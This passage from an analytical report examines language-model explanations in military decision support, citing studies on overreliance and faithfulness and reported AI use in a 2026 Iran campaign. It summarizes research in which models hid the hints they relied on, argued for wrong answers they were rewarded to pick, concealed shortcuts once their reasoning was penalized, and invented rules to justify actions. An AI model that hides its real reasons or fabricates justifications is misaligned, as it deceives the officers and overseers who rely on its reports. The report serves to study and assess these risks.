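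The explanations referred directly to the documents. For the windmill claim, the model wrote that the claim came from a shortened quotation and that, according to the original, within three years a well-placed windmill could generate as much energy as was used to build it. A reader could find that sentence in the document. Participants then had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

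| What participants saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not significant, so explanations caused no clear increase in overreliance when the evidence was one click away. However, they made people less likely to read all of the evidence. This did little harm when there were two short documents and the explanation quoted from them, but it could do more if an officer skips an important document, such as the weather report.

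The task was also forgiving. People could reject a verdict by asking for more research, without finding the right answer, and there was no penalty for the delay, whereas an officer who does more research while a missile approaches may lose the battery.

The effect was much worse in an experiment where the explanation replaced the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of these answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, one saw three passages chosen by a keyword search, and one saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

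People with explanations were the fastest, taking 25.4 seconds per answer compared with 45.8 for those with the full article. They accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only about 70% were right. People with the article accepted 71.5%, and those with passages accepted 64.7%. Together with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that people accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers when they had explanations, about a quarter when they had the article, and about a fifth when they had passages.

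The three groups' overall accuracy, between 80.8% and 85.7%, did not differ significantly, so this measure again did little to reveal the problem. People given explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, although they did not trust the explanations more than the other groups trusted the article or passages. An officer might likewise come to trust a classifier because another program's explanations of it are well written.

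Irons and colleagues note that their explanations were close to recommendations because they took a position on whether the answer was correct. They had instructed the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes produced objections to wrong ones. They suggest that explanations might do less harm if they presented evidence without urging a decision. The passages did roughly that, and they made people better at catching mistakes.

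### When a reader can check an explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers the best general account of these mixed results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the machine's answer. For example, if a machine reports that a maze has a route to the exit, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the machine also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, without needing to know how the machine found it.

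Many explanations describe how a program reached its prediction but give the user no way to tell whether the prediction is true. For example, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime may report that age and past arrests mattered most, but a judge cannot use that to check the prediction.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier results to see whether people and a machine together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the machine's answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three the machine's answer and confidence had been enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so when the results were already public.

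They also classed the LSAT explanations used by Bansal and colleagues as impossible to verify. Yet an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and explanations from ChatGPT-5 helped students with questions of the same kind. Whether people can check an answer therefore depends on the explanation as well as the task. An explanation that discusses every option helps the reader test them, while a sentence that defends one option leaves the reader to test the others alone.

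In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who mostly could not check the answers themselves. They showed each participant, a high school graduate, eight answers from a language model to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants judged whether each of the eight was correct. Each group had 25 people.

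| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative. That is slightly too harsh, because these arguments raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. But only the two-sided arguments made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgments and needs a larger test. People were most likely to call an explanation helpful when it was one-sided, which suggests that asking officers whether they like an explanation would be a poor way to evaluate it.

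*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring whether a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a better test for an explanation-only role than agreement, trust or satisfaction, all of which can rise while people miss more of the model's mistakes.

### From logic problems to radar tracks

None of these experiments used a radar track or an intelligence report, so applying their results to military decisions is an inference. The checkability condition suggests that success with logic problems will often not carry over to those decisions.

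The correct answer to a logic problem follows from the facts on the page. In the air defense case, an officer can also check each of the model's three sentences, but they fit an airliner as well as an attacker, so checking them does not verify the conclusion.

A more useful explanation would point to evidence that distinguishes the two possibilities, such as the weather map or the airliner's flight plan. It would help only if the officer could open that source in time. Participants in the fact-checking study had up to five minutes for one claim, while the officer has ninety seconds for the whole decision.

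Expertise does not remove this problem. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. The researchers warn that skilled professionals may accept plausible mistakes when they lack the time or resources to check.

Fused intelligence, which combines reports from several kinds of sources, is even harder to check. Suppose a model explains that an intercepted call, an informant and a drone video all place a commander in a building. The officer may have no access to the recording and no way to judge the informant, and the call and the informant might even be repeating the same rumor. The officer is then in much the same position as the people who read explanations without the article. When the officer cannot check the conclusion,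 it also matters more whether the explanation accurately describes what the conclusion is based on.

Some military questions resemble the logic problems. An image analyst can compare a model's description of a radar with the cited page of the manual and the photograph. A crew warned that its launchers will fire automatically can confirm this in the system's settings. Explanations are more likely to improve decisions in cases like these.

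The participants in these experiments were students, high school graduates and online workers, not serving military personnel. The West Point cadets were closer to military personnel, but they saw no explanations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes experiments on a more military task, in which people searched 200 photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with an imperfect aid. Some read a general explanation of the aid's false alarms, for example that the shading from a tree can look like a person. The review reports that people's trust and reliance depended on whether they could explain the aid's mistakes. The explanations in these experiments did not come from a language model.

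No published experiment appears to test a language model's explanations on serving crews, though armed forces may have run some privately. Experienced operators might do better than students because they know how their radar behaves and which claims to doubt, or worse because real service puts them under pressures that the cadets' survey left out.

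## Whether a model's explanation matches the decision it explains

An officer who cannot check whether an aircraft is hostile may still want to know why the model labeled it hostile. This requires a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that actually produced the label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

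Suppose rain weakened the airliner's radar echo, and the classifier labeled the airliner hostile mainly because most weak echoes in its training data came from attack drones. "The aircraft is descending toward the port" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the label. A faithful explanation would be "The label is based mostly on a weak echo."

Researchers cannot read the reasons for an output directly from a large neural network, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because these tests depend on different assumptions and may measure different things.

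### Changing the input to test the reason

The main test uses a model's explanation to predict how its output would change if the facts were different. If an aircraft's descent is the reason for its label, the same aircraft in level flight should get a different label. Researchers can change that one fact, run the model again and compare the outputs.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, applied this test to language models that make a choice and then name the three factors that most influenced it. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, measured two things that a reader might take "reason" to mean. A factor is necessary if changing it changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping it, while removing the other changeable information, preserves the output. They ran each altered input three times and gave every factor *f* two scores:

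necessity of *f* = share of runs in which the output changes after *f* changes

sufficiency of *f* = share of runs in which the output stays the same when only *f* remains

Scores for necessity and sufficiency can disagree. A classifier might label an aircraft hostile if it is descending or silent. If an aircraft is both, changing either fact alone leaves the label in place, so neither fact is necessary, but each is sufficient. An officer who read that the aircraft was labeled hostile because it was silent might wrongly expect the label to change if the aircraft replied.

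In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors, using 18 facts about the client, such as age, goals and wealth. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 invented chatbot requests from 1 to 5. Each request combined an ordinary question with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or a jailbreak (an attempt to get around the chatbot's safety rules). Four of the study's eight models were the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at different levels of reasoning effort.

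| Average across the eight models | Choosing an advisor | Rating a request |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Agreement between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Agreement is a rank correlation, on the same −1 to +1 scale as in the lumberjack research. With three factors and no ties, a model that always swapped two neighboring factors would score 0.5, and three of the four averages are lower.

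The omissions are more worrying for an officer, who cannot question a factor the explanation never mentions. But the advisor figures probably overstate the problem. They compare the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and with only three runs per fact, some of the 15 will score high by luck. The risk-task figures probably understate it, because a request with three or four risky passages leaves few or none unnamed. The results suggest that the models usually named factors that mattered and often left out others that mattered about as much.

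The models made these omissions even though their instructions described the test, which was to consider whether the outcome would change if a fact were different and whether that fact alone would determine it.

The models' explanations also tended to misidentify which risks most influenced the ratings. Jailbreak attempts appeared in the explanations most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the explanations may emphasize whichever risk seems most critical. An air defense model's explanation might similarly emphasize an aircraft's silence, because it seems threatening, when the aircraft's speed had more influence on the model's assessment.

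More reasoning reduced the omissions. When GPT-5.4 chose advisors without reasoning, it left out a more sufficient factor in 76% of its answers, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning setting. On the risk task, the figure fell from 25% to 3%. Its ordering of the factors did not improve as steadily.

This kind of test is much harder when models describe factors in their own words. When Pawar and colleagues allowed this and asked the same advisor question again, about 93% of the listed factors had different text. A fixed list of names cut that to about 24%. Much of the difference was paraphrase, but a tester checking three freely written sentences about an aircraft must first work out which input each one refers to.

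Pawar and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as "a set of testable claims" rather than a verified account. Their test shows how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, but not what happens inside the model. It also does not measure whether the explanations help people decide.

### Models that explain their own answers

Another test adds a factor to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They added cues to questions, such as a supposed expert's preferred answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

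In April 2025, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers gave each model questions with and without a hint. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

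Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer when a hint pointed to it. The models learned to choose that answer in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead.

In air defense, a commander's note that an attack is likely tonight could act as a hint. A model that assessed tracks itself might lean toward "hostile" because of the note, but cite only the aircraft's descent and silence. To the commander, the assessment would look like independent confirmation of the warning, even though the warning had partly caused it.

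These experiments used quiz questions that the models could often answer without much reasoning. Anthropic notes that on harder tasks a model may have to mention what it relies on. Another doubt is that planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) addresses this by studying ordinary questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

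In a newer study, Young tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hints they had used between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did, so a buyer cannot assume that a larger model gives more faithful explanations.

A keyword search by Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working, but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, though final answers may also omit it because they summarize. Either way, an officer who sees only a short final explanation could miss an influence that the longer working mentions.

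The results also depend on the scoring method and the type of hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test that used only one type of hint could therefore make the model look almost entirely faithful or almost entirely unfaithful.

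Training can make a model's stated reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

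In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, the use of such words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. After the penalized run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had become less reliable but not useless.

Designers of an explanation-only model could create a similar problem. If they penalized phrases such as "recommend engagement" during training, the model might stop using them but still select facts that favor firing. Google's run shows that removing a kind of wording does not necessarily remove the behavior behind it, though it did not test this case.

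Other evidence is more favorable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures whether an explanation helps another model predict how the first one will answer a similar question:

simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people make such predictions too, although the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the similar questions. Explanations made people less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. A similar benefit would help an officer predict how the model would label the same aircraft if it turned away or answered.

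A model can also explain its answer by naming a change to the input that would reverse it. A claim such as "This track would count as friendly if it had answered" is easier to test than a general statement about suspicious behavior. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests such claims by making the change and checking whether the answer reverses. But *From Plausible to Actionable* cautions that a model's output can vary from run to run and with small changes in wording, so a single successful reversal is weak evidence that the explanation matches the decision.

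### When one program explains another

A language model that explains a separate classifier's decision may have no access to the classifier's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg say that programs that learn to write explanations from examples written by people offer "no faithfulness guarantee". Asking the language model how it reached its own conclusions would not help, because the classifier produced the label.

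A separate classifier is often easier to test than a language model that does everything. Engineers can rerun the classifier with one fact changed. The scores below are invented and assume a classifier that labels an aircraft hostile if its score is above 0.5.

| Change to the airliner's data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| It stays in the civil corridor | 0.85 |
| It flies level | 0.81 |
| It answers identification requests | 0.79 |
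| Its radar echo is as strong as a typical airliner's | 0.22 |

The three original sentences about the corridor, the descent and the silence are all true, but none of those facts was necessary for the label. A language model would need these scores to report, rather than guess, that the label depended mainly on the echo.

Changing one fact at a time can miss the effect of facts in combination, such as an aircraft being both descending and silent. Some changes may also describe an aircraft unlike any in the classifier's training data, which makes the classifier's score unreliable.

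Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three achievements that people often confuse. Predicting a decision means getting the choice right. Giving a rationale means producing a coherent and plausible account of the choice. Explaining the decision requires evidence that the account matches what generated or shaped the choice. Wang's paper concerns human decisions, such as choices between gambles, and treats faithfulness to a model's own computation as a separate question. The same distinction can be applied to a classifier, where a convincing account of an output is weak evidence of what produced it.

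Wang warns that a successful predictor "followed by a persuasive narrator" can look like an explainer. A tester could check for this by keeping the airliner's data, changing the label from "hostile" to "friendly" and asking the language model for another explanation. If the new explanation is just as convincing, the persuasiveness of the original is no evidence that the "hostile" label is right or that the stated reasons are the classifier's.

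Wang accepts a rationale that helps its reader as an explanation for practical purposes, but not as evidence of why a decision occurred. An air defense crew might benefit from a true fact the classifier never used, such as the position of a storm, as long as the language model does not present it as the reason for the classifier's label.

A model may also justify a decision by citing a rule that does not exist. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested language models in *ARMOR 2025* on 519 multiple-choice questions about the US law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. One question is about the limits on an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

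Johns and colleagues at Virginia Tech report testing 21 models across 12 categories. They list average scores for 20 of the models, ranging from 81.1% to 95.4%. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The models did better at identifying facts, such as cues of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or resolving ambiguity. The top two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now old, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

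Johns and colleagues also write that some models "hallucinate rules or invent constraints when asked to justify actions". They don't report how often this happens. Their scores cover only the choice of answer, so a model could score 95% and still justify its correct answers with false rules. An officer who knows the rules might catch an invented one, but would find it much harder to spot a fabricated claim about how the classifier works.

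### True sentences that mislead

An explanation can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Here are two descriptions of the airliner near the port, with a few invented details added to the case:

> The aircraft left the civil air corridor four minutes ago and is descending toward the port. It has not answered two requests to identify itself. The classifier rates it hostile, with a score of 0.87.

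> The aircraft followed a civil air corridor until four minutes ago, when it turned to avoid a thunderstorm. It is descending at a normal rate for an airliner, and a scheduled flight is due to land nearby in fifteen minutes. It is not answering identification requests, which can happen when a transponder fails.

Neither description recommends anything, and a rule requiring every sentence to be true would allow both. But an officer who read only the first would have more reason to fire than one who read only the second.

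Both descriptions mention that the aircraft left the corridor, descended and did not answer, but they differ in the other facts they include. The first leaves out the storm and the scheduled flight. The second leaves out the classifier's label, and it gives an innocent cause for the silence without adding that an attacker would also have reason not to answer. If the aircraft were an attacker imitating an airliner, the second description would be the dangerous one.

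The order matters too. The first description ends with the label, so the facts before it read like the classifier's reasons, whether or not the classifier used them. If the second description began with the unanswered requests, the turn away from the storm might look like an excuse for suspicious behavior.

An explanation can mislead about certainty even when it reports the score correctly. The classifier did give a score of 0.87, but an officer may read this as an 87% chance that the aircraft is hostile. That is right only if about 87% of aircraft with such scores turn out to be hostile in similar conditions. Where hostile aircraft are rare, the true chance can be far lower, as in the earlier calculation.

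Tests of faithfulness do not solve this problem. If the classifier relied on the corridor, the descent and the silence, the first description is faithful. The storm could not be one of the classifier's reasons, because it had no weather data. A faithful explanation of a wrong label can therefore omit the fact that shows the label is wrong. The model could still add that the classifier does not use weather data, which would be true and would give the officer a reason to look at the weather map.

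## How language models have been used in military operations

A language model reportedly went beyond explanation in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, gathers intelligence and helps commanders decide what to strike. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

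### What Claude did inside Maven

The most specific evidence is for generating and ranking targets, but it is secondhand. Kane and Chaudhry are commentators citing a Washington Post report, and their wording does not show which tasks Claude did and which the rest of Maven did. Claude may have found targets in raw intelligence, or only ranked a list that analysts or image-recognition software had already drawn up. In both cases it ranked targets, which an explanation-only role forbids.

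Officials describe a narrower job, closer to summarizing. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to Newswav, a site that republishes news reports. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said that Maven and similar programs help gather information for decision-makers, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Cooper was speaking of "a variety of advanced AI tools", so it is unclear which of them did the sifting. His statement is also compatible with Kane and Chaudhry's account, since a system can sift data and then rank what it finds.

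In a video that Palantir posted in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven can identify potential targets and move them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider, according to ABC 17 News. The video is good evidence of what Maven can do, but not of what its language model does. It also comes from the company that sells the software and the official whose office promotes AI across the department.

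Other accounts describe AI being used for planning as well. Tech Brew cites experts who say the AI matches military units to missions, much as Uber matches passengers with drivers. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, who said the department had used many AI decision-support systems in the war, including for strike planning. Neither account attributes these tasks to Claude in particular.

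Of the ways Claude may have been used in the campaign, explanation has the least public evidence, because public accounts concentrate on targets and speed. An analyst could easily have asked Claude why a building was on the target list, and some probably did. Claude had a much wider role in the campaign, so it was not a trial of the explanation-only role, although officials say people still made every final decision.

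Outsiders can't determine what Claude did because the details are classified. NOTUS reported that even leaders of the House's defense committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran.

Evidence on accuracy is also limited. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. That figure is now old and covers image recognition, such as telling a truck from a tree. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but answering such questions is a different task from sorting supplied intelligence. Neither figure measures the share of wrong targets in Iran. However, a language model that ranks objects found by other software can pass on that software's mistakes, as the explainer built by Mallick and Choi passed on its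 classifier's.

### How much review the pace allowed

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days for the campaign as a whole, an average of about 342 a day. They also cite a later pace of 5,000 targets in a day, from the book *Project Maven*.

The time available to review each target depends on how many people did the reviewing:

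minutes per target = people on duty × share of their time spent on review × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

The figure 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Tech Brew reports that AI apparently reduced the staff needed in Iran to about 20 people. If those 20 worked in two 12-hour shifts, ten were on duty at any time. The table also includes a single post, staffed around the clock, that has to approve every target in turn.

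| Pace | One approver at a time | Ten staff, reviewing full time | Ten staff, reviewing half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day (first 24 hours) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 342 a day (campaign average) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 5,000 a day (reported later pace) | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 86 seconds |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. The number of targets can differ from the number of strikes, since one target may take several strikes and commanders may drop others from the list. Staff may have examined many of the targets weeks before the war. Lawyers and intelligence officers elsewhere may also have checked them, which would add to the total. But if two people had to check every target, each would have half the time shown.

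The middle estimate for the first day, seven minutes, is longer than participants had for each claim in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. A reviewer with seven minutes could check a couple of important claims about a building, but could hardly go back to the original intelligence and rebuild the case for striking it. The approver with 86 seconds would have about as long as the officer in the air defense case, and would then immediately face the next target.

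Automation could also leave more time for checking. In the Palantir video, Stanley said that the work had previously taken eight or nine systems. Staff who no longer have to switch between systems can spend the saved time examining each target, unless commanders use it to strike more targets. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo of the first day at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests that commanders used at least some of the saved time to strike faster. But they don't compare review times, so the faster tempo does not prove that each target received less attention.

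Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes Maven as optimized to process 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, ten people reviewing full time would have 36 seconds of staff time for each decision. This is the system's capacity, and nothing indicates that Central Command sustained such a rate. But it does show that human review is probably what slows the process down, and commanders who want to go faster will look for ways to shorten it.

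### The school at Minab

On 28 February a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran. It killed at least 175 people, mostly children, according to Common Dreams. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough about the strike to assign blame.

In March the New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible for the strike and that it was a targeting mistake. The Pentagon was more reserved in public at the time, and an official told NBC News, "The incident is under investigation." A newspaper report of a preliminary internal finding is strong evidence of American responsibility, but weaker than a published official report.

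Outdated intelligence reportedly led to the strike on the school. According to Vision of Humanity, satellite imagery showed that the school had shared a compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, until the two were separated in 2016. By the time of the strike, the school had an active website and appeared on Google Maps.

Nobody has publicly established that an AI system played a part. Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to answer by 20 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Vision of Humanity calls Maven's precise role, "if any", unconfirmed, and Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* also treats AI involvement as unconfirmed. People working without AI can also rely on an old record, so the mistake itself is not evidence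 that an AI system made it.

The reported cause still matters for the explanation-only role, because a faithful explanation would not have corrected it. Suppose a database listed the building as part of the base, and a language model told an officer, "This building stands inside a Revolutionary Guard compound." The sentence would match the database and give the real reason the building was on the list, but it would be ten years out of date. A test of faithfulness would not detect the error, because the sentence accurately describes a process that began from an outdated fact.

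A sentence giving the date of the newest image behind the entry could have helped. An officer who read that the image was more than a decade old would have a reason to look for a newer one, and could find a school's website in well under seven minutes. Without the date, an officer with a thousand other targets has no particular reason to doubt this one. Displaying a date does not require a language model, and a model's fluent prose can be dangerous here because it can restate an old record in the present tense.

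An earlier case suggests that investigators may never learn what part AI played in a given strike. In February 2024 the US carried out dozens of attacks on Iraqi government-aligned forces and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria, and acknowledged using AI to help. A joint investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as the first known civilian killed in such strikes. Yet when pressed about AI-enabled strikes that had reportedly killed civilians in Iraq that year, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

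The accountability argument for keeping a person in charge is weaker when no record shows what that person read or which software wrote it. Investigators can name the officer who approved a strike, but they can't judge the approval fairly without that record. Its absence would be just as damaging if the model were limited to explanation.

Even a complete record of the Minab strike would not show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common. Investigators would need to compare the share of strikes that were mistaken with and without the system, for similar targets and at a similar pace, and they cannot calculate either share from the total of 13,000 strikes.

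### The testimony of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions decision-support systems and lists the "erosion of meaningful human control" among the concerns.

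The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier. Some of the organizations had taken positions long before the war. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) refers to more than a decade of research and advocacy on the loss of human control over force. The testimony is therefore better read as an argument than as new evidence about the Iran campaign. Hawley had already reached much the same conclusion about Patriot.

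Supporters of military AI tend to want its role to stop short of the final decision. Wittman was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that "the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling" it. Another retired general, Joseph Votel, favored using AI in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people.

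Deptula's distinction between support and control is clear when a machine launches a weapon on its own, but it is less useful for a ranked list of 1,000 targets. The list counts as support because a person approves each strike, but it also determines which buildings that person considers and in what order. Whether it amounts to control depends on how often people reject or reorder the targets, and why. Approval was a real check if approvers in the Iran campaign rejected one target in five. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the list was excellent or that the check was weak, and only a later review of the targets could show which.

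In a letter to the congressional armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed a more demanding standard, under which a human operator would have to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". An operator would not meet this standard with only 86 seconds to review every source, or with an hour but only the model's summary to read. Either problem could arise as easily with an explanation-only model as with one that ranks targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that decision-support systems increase the pace and scale of decisions while producing recommendations that people cannot easily verify under time pressure.

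More time for review would not solve every problem. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, the scholars Dorsey and Elke Schwarz were concerned about bias in the algorithms and the loss of human skills. One example was "military age male", a criterion the US has used. With more time, a reviewer could confirm that a man fits that description but still not know whether he is a fighter. The criterion is too broad, as was the one Patriot used to identify anti-radiation missiles.

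Basic facts were still in dispute weeks after the hearing. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on use

Someone has to enforce a rule that limits a language model to explanation, and the model's supplier is an obvious candidate. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best public test of whether a supplier can enforce such a limit, although the one at issue was much looser than explanation only.

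Anthropic says it drew a red line at fully autonomous weapons, which would select and engage targets with no human involvement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). On 27 February, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon swiftly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted a new government requirement to allow "any lawful use" of its products. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 5 March. According to The Independent, the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said American forces would "never be held hostage by unelected tech executives and Silicon Valley ideology".

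Wilson's language has a serious argument behind it. Elected governments, not companies, answer for wars, and a commander cannot rely on software in planning if its maker might object to a mission halfway through. The argument for a supplier's limits is that the supplier may know best where its model fails, and that a lawful use can still be beyond what the model does reliably. "Any lawful use" does not limit the model's function, so if a person may lawfully consult a ranked target list, a supplier bound by that phrase cannot insist that its model only explain.

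Anthropic's red line would also have let Claude go beyond explanation. A model could rank a thousand targets as long as people made the decisions to strike. The reported use of Claude in Iran therefore does not show that the Pentagon crossed the line. The dispute tested whether a supplier could maintain any limit that its military customer rejected.

The supplier had considerable leverage at first. One day before the campaign began, Hegseth gave the order to treat the company as a risk. Central Command reportedly still used Claude in the campaign's opening hours, presumably because the military could not replace the model overnight.

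That changed within about two months. Kane and Chaudhry write that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A supplier can still refuse to let its own model be used for a task, which matters if that model is the best or only one available. But with eight suppliers, the Pentagon can take the same task to a competitor. A supplier may also be able to see little of what its model is doing on a classified network.

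Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain. But withdrawal would have the same weakness as a single supplier's red line unless nearly all capable suppliers took part.

The dispute suggests that an explanation-only role would be fragile if it depended on the supplier alone. It is only one case, though, and a less public disagreement, or a limit written into a contract before the military came to rely on the model, might have ended differently.

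### From explaining to recommending

A system's role can grow because more functions become useful. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, an expert says that earlier military AI used models built and trained for specific tasks, whereas language models in decision-support systems now combine satellite images, social media and intercepted messages to make recommendations, including about targets. A program trained only to find vehicles in photographs would need new engineering to rank them, but a language model that explains targets can also rank them if a user asks. Keeping its role narrow therefore depends on restrictions that someone has to add and maintain.

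Those restrictions also have to keep working through frequent changes of model. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which a presidential memorandum reinforced in June, calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release. A new model might not stay within its role, even if the one it replaced did so in tests a month earlier.
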